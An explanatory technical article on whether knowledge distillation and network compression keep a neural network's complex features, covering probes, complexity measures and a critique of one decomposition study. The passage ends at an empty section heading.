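# Do knowledge distillation and network compression preserve a network's complex features?

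## How networks are made smaller, and what it means to keep a feature

Knowledge distillation and network compression are two ways of getting a small neural network from a large one. In distillation, engineers train a smaller network (the student) to imitate a large trained network (the teacher). In compression, they shrink the trained network itself, mainly by pruning, which removes some of its weights (the numbers set by training), or by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A smaller network needs less memory and energy, may fit on a phone, and often scores nearly as well as the large one.

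A test score only measures how often a network is right, though, and two networks can reach the same answers through different computations. A large network needs a long chain of computation to detect some properties, and researchers have ways of measuring how long that chain is. Finding out whether a smaller version of the network still detects those properties requires examining its internal computations.

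### Layers, activations and features

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations, which the next layer takes as input. The final layer of an image classifier produces a score, called a logit, for each class, and the final layer of a language model produces one for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The nonlinear step allows a deep network to build one property out of others, because a stack of layers without it would be equivalent to a single layer without one.

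A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, such as fur in a photograph or an unclosed quotation mark. Each neuron in a layer has one activation, but features often don't have their own neurons, because single neurons respond to several things that seem unrelated, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Researchers therefore usually look for directions. If a layer has 500 activations, a direction is a list of 500 coefficients, and the strength of the feature is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its coefficient. Directions need not line up with neurons or be at right angles to one another. The superposition hypothesis is that a layer may therefore represent more features than it has neurons, provided that only a few are active at once. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey,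 Batson and colleagues (2025) accept that many concepts behave like directions, but point to models in which some do not.

The simplest tool for finding a direction is a linear probe. A researcher collects activations for inputs with and without some property, then fits a weighted sum that predicts whether an input has it. If the probe works on new inputs, the activations contain that information in a form a weighted sum can extract. A successful probe can still mislead. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives the example of a network with one direction for "red" and another for "triangle". A probe along the sum of the two will seem to have found a "red triangle" feature that the network never formed.

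A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that finds candidate directions without labels. It converts a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, then rebuilds the activations by adding up one learned direction for each nonzero number. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises having many nonzero numbers, in the hope that each number will represent a single feature.

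A circuit is a set of components in a network, and the connections between them, that together carry out one identifiable computation. In a language model, it might be the few components that continue the sequence "1, 2, 3".

### Distillation

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave distillation its name and its usual form. A classifier turns its logits z_i into probabilities with the softmax function, and they added a temperature T to it:

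p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax, and a higher T flattens the probabilities. Their example is a picture of a BMW, which a good network will very rarely mistake for a garbage truck, and far more rarely for a carrot. Suppose the teacher's logits for the three classes are 4, 2 and 0. At T = 1 the probabilities are about (0.87, 0.12, 0.02), and at T = 4 they are about (0.51, 0.31, 0.19). The second set still puts the BMW first, but it gives more weight to the wrong classes, whose probabilities indicate that the picture looks more like a truck than a carrot. The label "BMW" alone contains none of this information. The similarity structure among wrong answers is called dark knowledge.

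The student trains to reproduce these softened probabilities at the same temperature. The usual measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ_i p_i log(p_i/q_i), where p belongs to the teacher and q to the student; it is zero only when the two agree exactly. Where correct labels exist, most recipes add an ordinary term for them:

loss = (1 − α) · H(y, q at T = 1) + α · T² · KL(p‖q at T)

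H is the cross-entropy, which grows as the student gives the correct label y a lower probability, and α sets how much weight the teacher gets. Softened targets make the training signal about T² times smaller, and the factor T² compensates for this.

Both sets of probabilities in the BMW example contain the same information, since both come from the same logits, but the temperature changes how much that information affects training. If a student gives the BMW its correct 0.87 and splits the remainder evenly between truck and carrot, the divergence is about 0.04 at T = 1 and about 0.25 at T = 4, with the factor T² included. The loss at T = 4 therefore penalizes the student roughly six times as heavily for failing to rank the truck above the carrot. At very high temperatures, the loss becomes equivalent to the squared difference between the two networks' logits, provided each set of logits averages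 zero.

Soft targets can teach a student about a class that is missing from its training images. Hinton and colleagues trained a student on handwritten digits after removing every 3. During training, its only information about 3s came from the small probabilities the teacher assigned to "3" for images of other digits. After they raised a single constant, the student's bias towards answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. This result does not settle why soft targets help in general. Harutyunyan, Rawat and colleagues (2023), in *Supervision Complexity and its Role in Knowledge Distillation*, note that distillation also works with only two classes, where the targets can convey hardly any information about similarity between classes.

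Other methods match internal activations by adding a term to the loss that measures the distance between a chosen layer of the student and a chosen layer of the teacher on the same input. If the layers differ in width, a learned conversion usually connects them. *OPRD* (2026) is a recent example for language models. Another approach, which takes less computation, is to have the teacher write text and train the student on it as on any other text. In *Imprinting* (2026), for example, teachers answered science and mathematics questions step by step, and the students trained only on the correct answers.

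These signals constrain the student to very different degrees. Written text gives only one token at each position, while the teacher's probabilities rank the whole vocabulary. Training on those probabilities still doesn't directly constrain the student's internal activations. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), the alignment between student and teacher features was low even when the two networks had the same design and starting weights. However, the measure compares activations unit by unit, so a student with the same features on different units would also have scored low. Matching activations does constrain the student internally, but only at the chosen layers, and that part of the loss doesn't require later layers to use the activations they receive.

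### Pruning and quantization

Pruning deletes weights from a trained network. The method in *Deep Compression* (Han, Mao and Dally, 2015) permanently sets every weight smaller than a threshold to zero, then trains the network further so that the remaining weights adjust. It kept 11% of the 61 million weights of AlexNet, an image classifier, including 84% of the weights in the first layer but only 9% in each of two large layers near the end. Those two layers held about 55 million of the weights and had the most redundancy, so the larger cuts there don't show that pruning preferentially removes complex features. Removing half the weights is now common with language models, as in the comparison of methods in *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026). Some methods remove whole layers, which reduces the number of successive steps in the network's computation.

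Quantization keeps every connection but stores its weight less precisely. Han and colleagues sort a layer's weights into clusters and give each cluster one shared value, which they tune with further training. In their example, 16 weights at 32 bits each take 512 bits. With four clusters, the layer needs only four 32-bit values and a 2-bit pointer for each weight. That takes 160 bits, which is 3.2 times smaller. Pruning, quantization and a final lossless coding step together shrank AlexNet from 240 MB to 6.9 MB, and its error rate stayed at 42.78%. Standard settings for language models today store weights in 4 bits, or both weights and activations in 8 bits.

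Pruning and quantization start from the teacher's weights, so everything the large network could compute is there at the outset, and the question is how much compression damages it. In distillation, the student may start from random weights, in which case it has to learn each feature from scratch. But a student can also start from some of the teacher's weights. Von Rad and colleagues describe a common pipeline in which engineers prune a language model and then distil the original into the pruned model.

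### Three senses of "preserved"

Someone who claims that a small network has kept a feature may mean any of three things:

- the feature is still present, in that a probe can read it out of the activations;
- the network still uses it, in that its output changes when someone alters the feature;
- the network still computes it by the same steps.

Barez and colleagues require a feature to both predict a concept and causally affect what the network does. It is better to treat these conditions separately when judging small networks, because compression could break one and leave the other intact.

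They also call for different tests. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, use linear probes to find the layer at which a numeral becomes readable, and activation patching to check whether the answer depends on a given component. In patching, they run the network on a scrambled prompt, copy in one component's activations from the intact prompt, and measure how much this restores the right answer. Researchers have to compare circuits to establish that two networks follow the same steps, and a student's circuits can differ from its teacher's. A sparse autoencoder is not enough for this because, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, its dictionary describes the activations that enter and leave a mechanism but not the mechanism itself.

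Suppose a teacher network reads lines of program code and flags any line that ends with a bracket still open. It does this over several layers by pairing each closing bracket with an earlier opening one.

Student A counts the opening brackets, subtracts the closing ones, and flags the line if the result is above zero. On tidy code, its count of open brackets matches the teacher's, a probe can read that count, and the flag depends on it. On the line "())(", the teacher finds one bracket open, while student A counts two of each kind and so finds none open. Student A has the feature and uses it, but computes it by different steps, and the difference shows only on unusual input.

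Student B flags lines that end in a comma, because programmers often break a line at a comma inside brackets. Its activations also contain both bracket counts, so a linear probe will recover the number of open brackets from them as accurately as from student A's. But changing the counts does not affect the flag. On a test set of ordinary code, the teacher and students might all score about the same.

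Failed probes need to be interpreted as carefully as successful ones, because a feature that a linear probe no longer detects may have changed form rather than disappeared. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* mentions a case in which researchers could find a representation only with nonlinear probes, and interventions confirmed that the network used it.

### The control network

Two networks that learn from the same data will resemble each other to some extent even without distillation. To find out what distillation adds, researchers need a control network that has the student's size and design but is trained without the teacher.

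*Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (2026) compares ResNet image classifiers trained with and without distillation on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The teacher, a ResNet-50, reached 95.36% accuracy. A much smaller ResNet-18 reached 94.86% when trained alone, 94.91% when trained to match the teacher's outputs, and 94.95% when trained to match the teacher's features. Both gains from distillation are smaller than the spread between repeated runs.

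The control also has to be fair. In the digit experiments of Hinton and colleagues, the teacher made 67 errors, the distilled student 74, and a network of the student's size 146. This effect is much larger, but the control was trained without any regularization (measures that discourage a network from memorising its training examples), and soft targets are a form of regularization. To control for this, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, keep the distillation loss but replace the teacher's probabilities with a uniform distribution, which contains no information about the input. In many of their experiments, this uninformative teacher produced the largest improvement in accuracy. Their second control is a network trained independently from the same starting weights, but with the data in a different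 order. They report transfer only where the student resembles the teacher significantly more than both controls do.

The same caution applies to counts of features. Kang and Kim (2026), in *What Do Students Learn?*, compared ResNet-18 students with ResNet-152 teachers and with ResNet-18 networks trained alone. The students shared 170 groups of features with the teachers, while the networks trained alone shared 96, so only the difference of 74 is evidence for an effect of distillation.

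When engineers make a student by pruning its teacher, they need another control: the same pruned network given the same further training on ordinary data. Comparing the student with a fresh network of the same size would confuse what it learned by imitation with what it inherited from the teacher's weights.

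## Measures of how complex a learned feature is

A feature's complexity usually means the amount of computation a network needs to produce it from the raw input. An image classifier can detect blue sky in its first few layers but may need most of its depth to detect an insect's legs. Researchers can measure this by training networks of different depths to reproduce a layer's activations, or by probing each layer of the original network to see where the feature becomes readable. Other measures are based on how many parts of the input a feature depends on, or how sharply it changes as the input changes. Different measures can rank the same two features in opposite orders.

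### Complexity order

The depth of a network only sets an upper limit on the complexity of its features. A deep network trained on a linear regression problem may learn nothing that needs more than one layer. To measure the complexity that a network really uses, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting and Disentangling Feature Components of Various Complexity from DNNs*, split a layer's activations f(x) into a sum:

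f(x) = c_1(x) + c_2(x) + … + c_L(x) + Δf(x)

The component c_l is the part of the feature that a network with l nonlinear layers can compute but one with l − 1 cannot. Its complexity order is l. Computing the remainder Δf takes more than L layers.

Ren and colleagues find the components by distillation. They train a disentangler network Φ_l, which has l nonlinear layers, to reproduce the activations from the same images, with the squared error as its loss:

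loss = ‖f(x) − Φ_l(x)‖²

They do this at several depths and subtract each output from the next:

c_l(x) = Φ_l(x) − Φ_{l−1}(x), with c_1(x) = Φ_1(x)

To save computation, Ren and colleagues trained disentanglers of only six depths: 4, 7, 13, 25, 49 and 97 nonlinear layers. The component labelled 13 is therefore the output of the 13-layer disentangler minus that of the 7-layer one, and covers orders 8 to 13. Each component has as many numbers as the layer. The method divides up a whole layer and does not score individual features such as fur. When they visualized the components, the simple ones mostly showed an object's general shape, and the complex ones showed finer detail and noise.

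The size of a component is its variance share, Var[c_l] / Var[f], where the variance is the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. Since a large component may still be useless, Ren and colleagues also measure effectiveness, using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. A component's Shapley value is how much adding it lowers the training loss, averaged over every order in which the components could be added to the remainder. Suppose the loss is 2.0 with neither of two components, 1.2 with only the simple one, 1.8 with only the complex one and 0.8 with both. The simple component lowers the loss by 0.8 if it is added first and by 1.0 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0.9. The complex component's is 0.3, and the two values add up to the total reduction of 1.2. A component's effectiveness is its Shapley value divided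 by its standard deviation.

The over-fitting score applies the same rule to the gap between test loss and training loss. If the simple component lowers the training loss by 0.9 but widens the gap by 0.18, its score is 0.18 / 0.9 = 0.2.

Reliability is the extent to which independently trained networks learn the same thing. To measure it, Ren and colleagues train one disentangler to reproduce the activations of both the network under study and two strong reference networks. The disentangler has a shared body and a separate linear output layer for each network. An extra loss term trains each output to retain enough information for a linear map to recover the shared body's output. Linear maps can then also convert one network's version into another's. The reliability at depth l is the variance of the part the networks have in common divided by the variance of Φ_l.

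On CIFAR-10, networks trained on more images had nearly the same variance shares as networks trained on fewer, but higher reliability. The most effective components were simple ones in shallow networks and medium-order ones in deep networks. Accuracy rose when Ren and colleagues replaced a trained network's activations with the output of the 7-layer disentangler, so some of what the disentangler left out was probably noise. A small network that loses high-order components may therefore lose nothing useful.

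### Weaknesses of the decomposition

A single nonlinear layer can approximate any continuous function if it is wide enough, so "cannot compute with l − 1 layers" is a meaningful criterion only for networks of limited width. Ren and colleagues therefore varied the width of the disentanglers, and the variance shares stayed similar. They also trained networks to imitate random networks with 0, 2, 8, 26 or 80 nonlinear layers, and those with deeper targets generally had more complex components. Both results support using the shares to compare networks.

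They support the absolute numbers much less. Ren and colleagues concede that disentanglers underfit. A disentangler as deep as the original network should be able to copy its activations exactly, but training doesn't achieve this in practice. The networks in the imitation test had 19 nonlinear layers, so a 25-layer disentangler could already have represented everything in them, and any variance in their 49-layer and 97-layer components must come from imperfect training.

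Training errors can also be mistaken for complexity. Suppose two disentanglers of different depths both reproduce the activations except for independent errors, each with 5% of the original variance. Their difference then has 10% of the original variance, although the extra layers contributed nothing. One could measure the size of this effect by training two disentanglers of the same depth from different starting weights and computing the variance of their difference.

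The shares need not add up to one either, because the components can be correlated. If training stops early, a shallow disentangler might output 0.6 times the correct deviation from the mean and a deeper one 0.9 times. The components are then 0.6, 0.3 and a remainder of 0.1 times the same signal, with variance shares of 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. These add up to 0.46, and the correlations between components account for the other 0.54. In a chart of the shares, the deeper component would look a quarter as important as the shallow one, although it contributes half as much to the signal.

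A component's share of the variance, even when measured correctly, is weak evidence of how much a network depends on it. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report an easy feature (the value of one binary input) and a hard one (whether the sum of four other inputs is odd). The networks learned to report both perfectly, yet the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the last layer before the output. Training on the hard feature first reduced the difference but did not remove it. One exception to the pattern was an experiment in which the shape of objects accounted for more variance in ResNets than their colour did, although colour was easier to learn.

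Ren and colleagues also used the shares of reliable and unreliable components to predict the accuracy of held-out networks, with an average error of 2.73 percentage points on CIFAR-10. That error is small compared with the range of accuracies, 28.73% to 72.83%, but most of the range came from training the networks on different numbers of images, from 200 to 5,000. Predicting each network's accuracy as the average of the other networks trained on the same number of images would have given a smaller error, about 1.3 points. The shares may have predicted accuracy mainly because they reflect how much data a network was trained on.

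### The layer-wise complexity score

Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, score individual features by how late they become readable inside the network that learned them. Ordinary information theory can't capture this. Encrypting a photograph reversibly leaves all of its information in place, but makes it much harder to tell whether the photograph contains a dog. Fel and colleagues therefore use V-information, which counts only the information that a chosen kind of decoder can extract. Their decoder is a linear probe. For a feature with value z and a layer l, the information is

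I_l = Var(z) · R²_l

where R²_l is the fraction of the variation in z that the best probe on layer l can predict. Averaging over the n layers gives the complexity score:

K = 1 − (1/n) · Σ_l I_l

A simple feature has a K near 0 and a complex one a K near 1. (One sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the formula and the appendix agree.) The following numbers are invented, for a network with four layers and features with a variance of 1:

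| Feature | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue sky | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Insect legs | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

K is an average, so it doesn't show how readability changes from layer to layer. A feature with a readability of 0.3 at every layer would also score 0.7, although it never becomes properly readable. Fel and colleagues largely avoid this case by taking their features from the penultimate layer, where probes should be able to read them. The score also depends on the network. The same feature could score differently in a student with 8 layers and a teacher with 50, even if both need five layers to compute it.

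The score K assumes that every layer encodes the feature in the form that best suits a linear probe. If a layer encodes the information nonlinearly, K overestimates the feature's complexity. Fel and colleagues think the assumption is reasonable for a trained network, because training pushes a classifier to make its classes linearly separable, but they acknowledge that it fails early in training.

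K can also be too low. If insect legs usually appear against green leaves, a probe on the first layer can partly predict the legs from the colour green, and K counts this as information about the legs. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) recommends comparing a probe's score with a floor, the score possible from simpler information, and a ceiling, the score possible from the full input. It builds on conditional probing, in which researchers train one probe on a baseline and another on the baseline plus a deeper layer, and count only the improvement. With colour as the baseline, the green of the leaves would no longer count as information about the legs.

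### Simple and complex features in an image classifier

Fel and colleagues applied the score to a ResNet50 trained on the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet. They used a dictionary method, similar in purpose to a sparse autoencoder, to extract 10,000 features, ten for each class, from a layer of 2,048 channels. Classifications from the rebuilt activations matched the originals more than 99% of the time. They then grouped the features into 150 clusters and examined 30 clusters across the range of complexity.

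The simple clusters included sky, grass, straight lines, blurred backgrounds and watermarks. Clusters of medium complexity included trademarks, poor image quality and parts of people, although ImageNet has no class for humans. The complex ones included ears, curves, whiskers and insect legs. Image networks are known to have trouble tracing thin, winding shapes such as whiskers and legs.

Each block in a ResNet adds its result to its input, so information has a path through the block that leaves it unchanged. For the 100 simplest features, this path already carried nearly all of the final information after about the third block. The network built up the 100 most complex features gradually across the blocks.

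Complex features also tended to appear later in training. Fel and colleagues scored how late each feature became readable by averaging over training epochs instead of layers, and this score correlated moderately with K, at nearly 0.5.

Fel and colleagues measured a feature's importance by the average size of its contribution to a class logit. After one epoch, importance had no clear relation to complexity. By the end of training, complex features were less important on average. Yet accuracy dropped noticeably when they removed the most complex features step by step, so features that each contribute little, which they call support features, can still matter together.

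During training, average complexity rose quickly and then levelled off, but it fell among the top 1% of features by importance, because the network came to compute them in earlier layers. Fel and colleagues compare this to sedimentation. A high K partway through training therefore doesn't prove that a feature needs all those layers. The same network may later compute it in fewer layers, and a distilled student might too.

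Some of these correlations could partly reflect scale. K depends on a feature's variance, so a feature whose value barely changes gets a high K even if every layer encodes it perfectly. Such a feature would also tend to contribute little to the logits and be scored as learned late in training. Fel and colleagues say the variance is typically around 1, or less with some kinds of normalization, which reduces the problem but doesn't rule it out. Standardizing every feature first would remove it.

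Two further results are harder to explain by scale. When Fel and colleagues added random noise to the image, complex features changed more than simple ones, whereas features with little variance should change less. Complex features were also less redundant, in that hiding 10%, 50% or 90% of the neurons in the layer destroyed more of the information about them. Pruning might therefore damage complex features more easily, though it usually removes weights, not whole neurons, and retraining may repair some of the damage.

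### Interaction order, frequency and eigenvalues

Quanshi Zhang, who worked on the complexity order, has since studied a measure that ignores layers altogether. It asks how many parts of the input have to be present together. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, divide an image into patches and hide some of them by substituting an average value. If v(S) is the network's output when only the patches in S are visible, the interaction of patches i and j in the context S is

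Δ(i, j, S) = [v(S + i + j) − v(S + j)] − [v(S + i) − v(S)]

Δ is how much patch j changes the contribution of patch i. The interaction of order m is the average of Δ over all contexts of m other patches. Suppose a network outputs 1 if all four patches of a cat's face are visible and 0 otherwise. For any two patches, Δ is 1 if the other two are visible and 0 if not. The interaction is therefore entirely of order 2, the highest order possible with four patches.

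Deng and colleagues found that convolutional networks, transformers and several other designs all have strong interactions at low and high orders and weak ones at middle orders. They attribute the weakness at middle orders to the number of possible contexts, which is largest there and makes the training signal inconsistent. When they changed the loss to favour low orders, networks generalized better and were more robust. Favouring high orders helped networks fit the training data.

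A related definition of order counts all the inputs in an interaction, so the cat's face would have order four. Using this definition, *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) also concludes that high-order interactions carry over less well from training to test data. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) describes two phases of training, in which a network first loses its medium- and high-order interactions and then learns increasingly complex ones. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023) reports that networks often wrongly encode a high-order concept as a mixture of low-order ones. The comma detector in the earlier bracket example was a similar substitution.

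A feature can be complex by interaction order but simple by depth, or the reverse. To detect whether 20 binary inputs are all 1, a network can add them up, subtract 19 and set any negative result to zero. This feature involves all 20 inputs but needs only one nonlinear layer. In contrast, a function of a single input can zigzag many times as that input increases. A narrow deep network can double the number of zigzags with each layer, while a shallow network needs more and more neurons to match it.

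The zigzag is also complex in the sense that it has a high frequency, meaning its output changes many times over a small range of inputs. Researchers who study learning mathematically often use a more general measure based on eigenvalues. They make a table of how similarly a network treats each pair of inputs, then split it into patterns of outputs, each with an eigenvalue. If two inputs have a similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of 1 with itself, the pattern that gives both the same output has an eigenvalue of 1.9, and the pattern that gives them opposite outputs has an eigenvalue of 0.1. Patterns with small eigenvalues take longer to learn because they separate inputs that the network treats as nearly alike. Theorists who study distillation examine how much a student shrinks these patterns.

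### Rare features

A feature's rarity doesn't determine its complexity. The word "zyzzyva" may appear only once in many millions of words of a language model's input, but its identity is readable as soon as it enters the first layer. A feature for an unclosed bracket is constantly active in program code, yet the model has to match brackets over a long stretch of text to compute it.

Lampinen and colleagues varied rarity and complexity independently. They trained networks on two easy features and two hard ones, with one of each kind present in 50% of the examples and the other two in 10%. The networks learned all four perfectly. Both rarity and difficulty lowered the variance that a feature explained, so a researcher can't tell from a small variance alone which of the two caused it.

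The layer-wise score can also make a rare feature look complex. A feature that equals 1 in 10% of images and 0 in the rest has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so unless it is standardized first, its K cannot fall below 0.91, even if the feature is as simple as a red border. A compressed network that fails on unusual inputs may have lost features that are simple but rarely used.

### Measures for language models

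Most of the evidence on complexity order and layer-wise scores comes from image classifiers. Researchers have recently proposed several measures for language models, but they measure different things. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses a structured notation to describe what activates a feature, then infers the feature's complexity from the description. Features from later layers needed longer and more abstract descriptions. This method scores individual features, but a feature with a short description, such as "the number is prime", can still require a long computation.

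*Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction* (2025) rates tasks and texts by how hard it is to predict a model's internal activations as it reads them. The experiments added a layer to a Llama model with 3 billion weights and trained only that layer. Next-token prediction error did not separate simple material, such as software licences and random text, from complex material, such as literature and code, because a text can be hard to predict without requiring much computation. Interaction order can also be applied to language. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) reports that, for a typical input, only about 50 to 150 interactions between tokens have a noticeable effect, and that many of them correspond to phrases.

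The measure closest to the idea of depth comes from Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*. Each layer of a transformer adds an update to a running list of activations. For two layers, Kim and Lim compute the later layer's update with and without the earlier layer, and take the difference. If there is none, the layers work independently. For three or more layers, they also subtract everything that smaller groups of those layers account for, leaving only what requires the whole group, and divide its size by that of the last layer's update. In Pythia-6.9B, an openly released language model, this ratio rose from 0.02 before training to 1.40 after it for groups of six neighbouring layers. (It can exceed 1 because the parts of an update may partly cancel.)

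The models use these joint computations. Removing the three-layer part from Pythia-6.9B multiplied its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 809, while removing a random direction of equal size doubled it. For Amber-7B, the figures were 1.8 and 1.05. The size of the effect therefore varies widely, but removing the joint part raised perplexity more than the random removal did in all 35 comparisons. Skipping layers, as the method requires, puts a model into states that never occur in normal use, and Kim and Lim tested only neighbouring layers. The method also scores groups of layers, so it can't identify which features depend on the joint computation.

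The layer-wise score is not specific to images. Researchers could take features from a sparse autoencoder and probe each layer of a language model for them. They would need to probe more than one token, because a model might work out that a bracket is open at the bracket itself and copy the result to the current word only in a late layer. Probes on the current word alone would then give a high K to a feature the model had computed early.

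## The direct test: decomposing a compressed and a distilled image classifier

Ren and colleagues used their decomposition to compare an image classifier with a compressed version of it and with a student distilled from it. They concluded that compression left the mix of simple and complex components unchanged, and that distillation helped the student learn more reliable features. The conclusion about compression is plausible, though it depends partly on a measure that is not very sensitive. The conclusion about distillation is much weaker, because the student had too few layers to contain the complex components that Ren and colleagues measured in it.

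### The three networks

Ren and colleagues used Deep Compression, the pruning and quantization method that shrank AlexNet, to compress a ResNet-32 trained on CIFAR-10. In an example from their supplement, pruning reduced the number of weights by a factor of 5.88, and quantization stored each remaining weight in 8 or 5 bits. The original network in this example was trained on only 1,000 of the 50,000 available training images.

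The distilled student network had 7 nonlinear layers and the same design as the 7-layer disentangler. It was trained to reproduce the output of the ResNet-32's last residual block, which holds the activations just before the classification step.

The student was shallower than its teacher but probably not smaller. A standard ResNet-32 for CIFAR-10 has 31 nonlinear layers, with 16 to 64 channels each, and just under half a million weights. The disentanglers' standard width is 128 to 512 channels. With the usual 3 × 3 filters, a 7-layer network of that width has about 5 million weights, roughly ten times as many as the teacher. The experiment therefore tests what happens when a network loses depth. A student designed to save memory would be narrow as well as shallow, and might lose more.

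Ren and colleagues then trained disentanglers of the usual six depths, from 4 to 97 nonlinear layers, on the activations of each of the three networks. They compared the resulting components on four measures: share of the variance, reliability (how far other networks learn the same thing), effectiveness (how much they lower the training loss, relative to their size) and over-fitting. The table gives the differences they report relative to the original ResNet-32.

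| Measure | Pruned and quantized network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| Variance shares | No change | More in low-order components |
| Reliability | No change | Higher for complex components |
| Effectiveness | Lower for simple components | Higher for simple components |
| Over-fitting | Higher for simple components | Lower for complex components |

They plot these results and describe the direction of each difference, but they don't state its size or how much it would vary if they trained the networks again.

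### What the compressed network kept

Pruning and quantization left all the network's layers in place, so its architecture still allowed complex components. The unchanged variance shares suggest that the network kept them, but the shares are not a sensitive test. They had barely differed between networks trained on few images and networks trained on many, even though the accuracy of those networks varied widely, so they might not change when pruning damages a network either.

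Reliability is more informative because it did rise with the number of training images. If pruning had turned much of what the network learned into noise, reliability should have fallen, but Ren and colleagues report that it did not.

Neither measure shows that the compressed network kept the *same* components. Variance shares measure only how large each component is. Reliability measures how much a network has in common with two reference ResNet-44s trained on all of CIFAR-10. The original and compressed networks could each have 70% in common with the references, but not the same 70%. A more direct test would run both networks on the same images and check whether a linear map can convert each component of one into the corresponding component of the other.

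The two changes that Ren and colleagues did find in the simple components, lower effectiveness and more over-fitting, may be one change measured twice. Both measures depend on how much a component lowers the training loss, and the over-fitting score divides by that amount. Suppose a simple component lowers the training loss by 1.0 and widens the gap by 0.2, for a score of 0.20. If after compression it lowers the loss by only 0.8 but still widens the gap by 0.2, the score rises to 0.25. Its effectiveness also falls by a fifth if its variance stays the same.

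Effectiveness is also harder to compare between different networks because it depends on the scale of the activations. Doubling every activation in the layer and halving the weights applied to them would leave the network's outputs unchanged but halve the effectiveness of every component. Retraining after pruning could change the scale like this. The over-fitting score does not depend on scale, so such a change could not explain the increase in over-fitting.

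However, the retraining itself could explain it. Deep Compression gives the network extra passes over its training images, which may have made it fit them too closely. The appropriate control is the original, unpruned network with the same amount of extra training.

Ren and colleagues reported damage to simple components, although the low redundancy of complex features in Fel and colleagues' experiments gave some reason to expect more damage to complex ones. But Ren and colleagues also found that high-order components had little effectiveness before compression, so there was little to reduce. Their result is evidence that a moderately compressed classifier keeps its complexity profile, but not strong evidence that complex features withstand pruning better than simple ones.

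### Complex components in a seven-layer student

The student has 7 nonlinear layers, so by the definition of complexity order, everything in its activations has an order of 7 or less. A 7-layer disentangler has the same design as the student and could reproduce its activations exactly by learning the same weights. With perfect training, the student's components at 13, 25, 49 and 97 layers would all be zero.

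Yet Ren and colleagues report that the student's complex components were more reliable and less over-fitted than the teacher's. The components they measured must have come from imperfect training of the disentanglers, which could produce this result. For example, if the 7-layer disentangler reproduces the student's activations at 0.90 times their proper strength and the 13-layer one at 0.95 times, the difference between them is 0.05 times the student's signal. The method labels this difference a complex component, but it has the same content as the simple components, so it would be about as reliable and as free of over-fitting as they are.

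Training errors can also be random, in which case the leftover component would be noise. Ren and colleagues do not separate the two kinds of error. In the 2021 conference version of the paper, they start each deeper disentangler from the trained weights of the shallower one. This should reduce the random part, because successive disentanglers then share many errors, but it would not remove the shortfall in strength.

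Ren and colleagues argue that the measurements allow a fair comparison between networks even though disentanglers underfit. The comparison is fair if underfitting causes about the same error in every network. But the error may well differ here, because one network has the same design as the disentanglers and the other two have 31 narrow layers.

The student could still serve as a control. It contains nothing above order 7, so any variance the method assigns to its higher orders estimates the method's error. If the teacher's share above order 7 is much larger than the student's, the excess is probably real complexity. If the shares are similar, the decomposition has not shown that the teacher has complex components. The teacher's highest orders provide another check, because a component that needs 50 to 97 layers cannot exist in a 31-layer network.

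Another weakness of the reliability claim is that Ren and colleagues compute reliability for a disentangler's whole output, including all the simpler components, rather than for each component separately. A network whose simple components make up a larger share of that output can therefore appear to have more reliable complex components. Suppose that simple components are 80% reliable and complex ones 40% reliable in both networks, and that the components are uncorrelated. If complex components make up 40% of the teacher's measured variance and 10% of the student's, reliability at 25 layers, the largest depth plotted, is 64% for the teacher and 76% for the student.

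### What distillation itself contributed

The student's design also explains why it had more low-order components. To analyse the teacher, Ren and colleagues train a 7-layer disentangler to reproduce the teacher's last block, and they class whatever it fails to reproduce as higher-order. To distil the teacher, they train a network of the same design to reproduce the same activations. If both use squared error as their loss, these are two runs of one procedure. The student would then lack whatever the method classes as complex in the teacher, apart from differences between runs.

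A 7-layer network trained without the teacher's activations would also have no components above order 7. Without such a control, we cannot tell whether distillation gave the student a simpler mix of components than ordinary training would have.

The same gap affects the finding that the student's simple components were more effective. Complex components can account for part of the reduction in the teacher's training loss, but the student has little besides simple components, so they must account for nearly all of the reduction in its loss. Distillation may also have improved the simple components, for example by filtering out noise in the teacher's activations, but the experiment can't separate this from the effect of the student's shallowness.

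*Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge* (2020), an earlier study from the same research group, includes the missing comparison between distilled networks and networks that learn from the raw data. Its hypotheses are that distillation makes a network learn more visual concepts, learn them simultaneously instead of one after another, and follow a steadier direction during training. The study separates concepts by whether they are relevant to the task, not by how complex they are, so a student could gain many relevant concepts and still lose the ones that take the most layers to compute.

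### Whether the classifier needed the lost components

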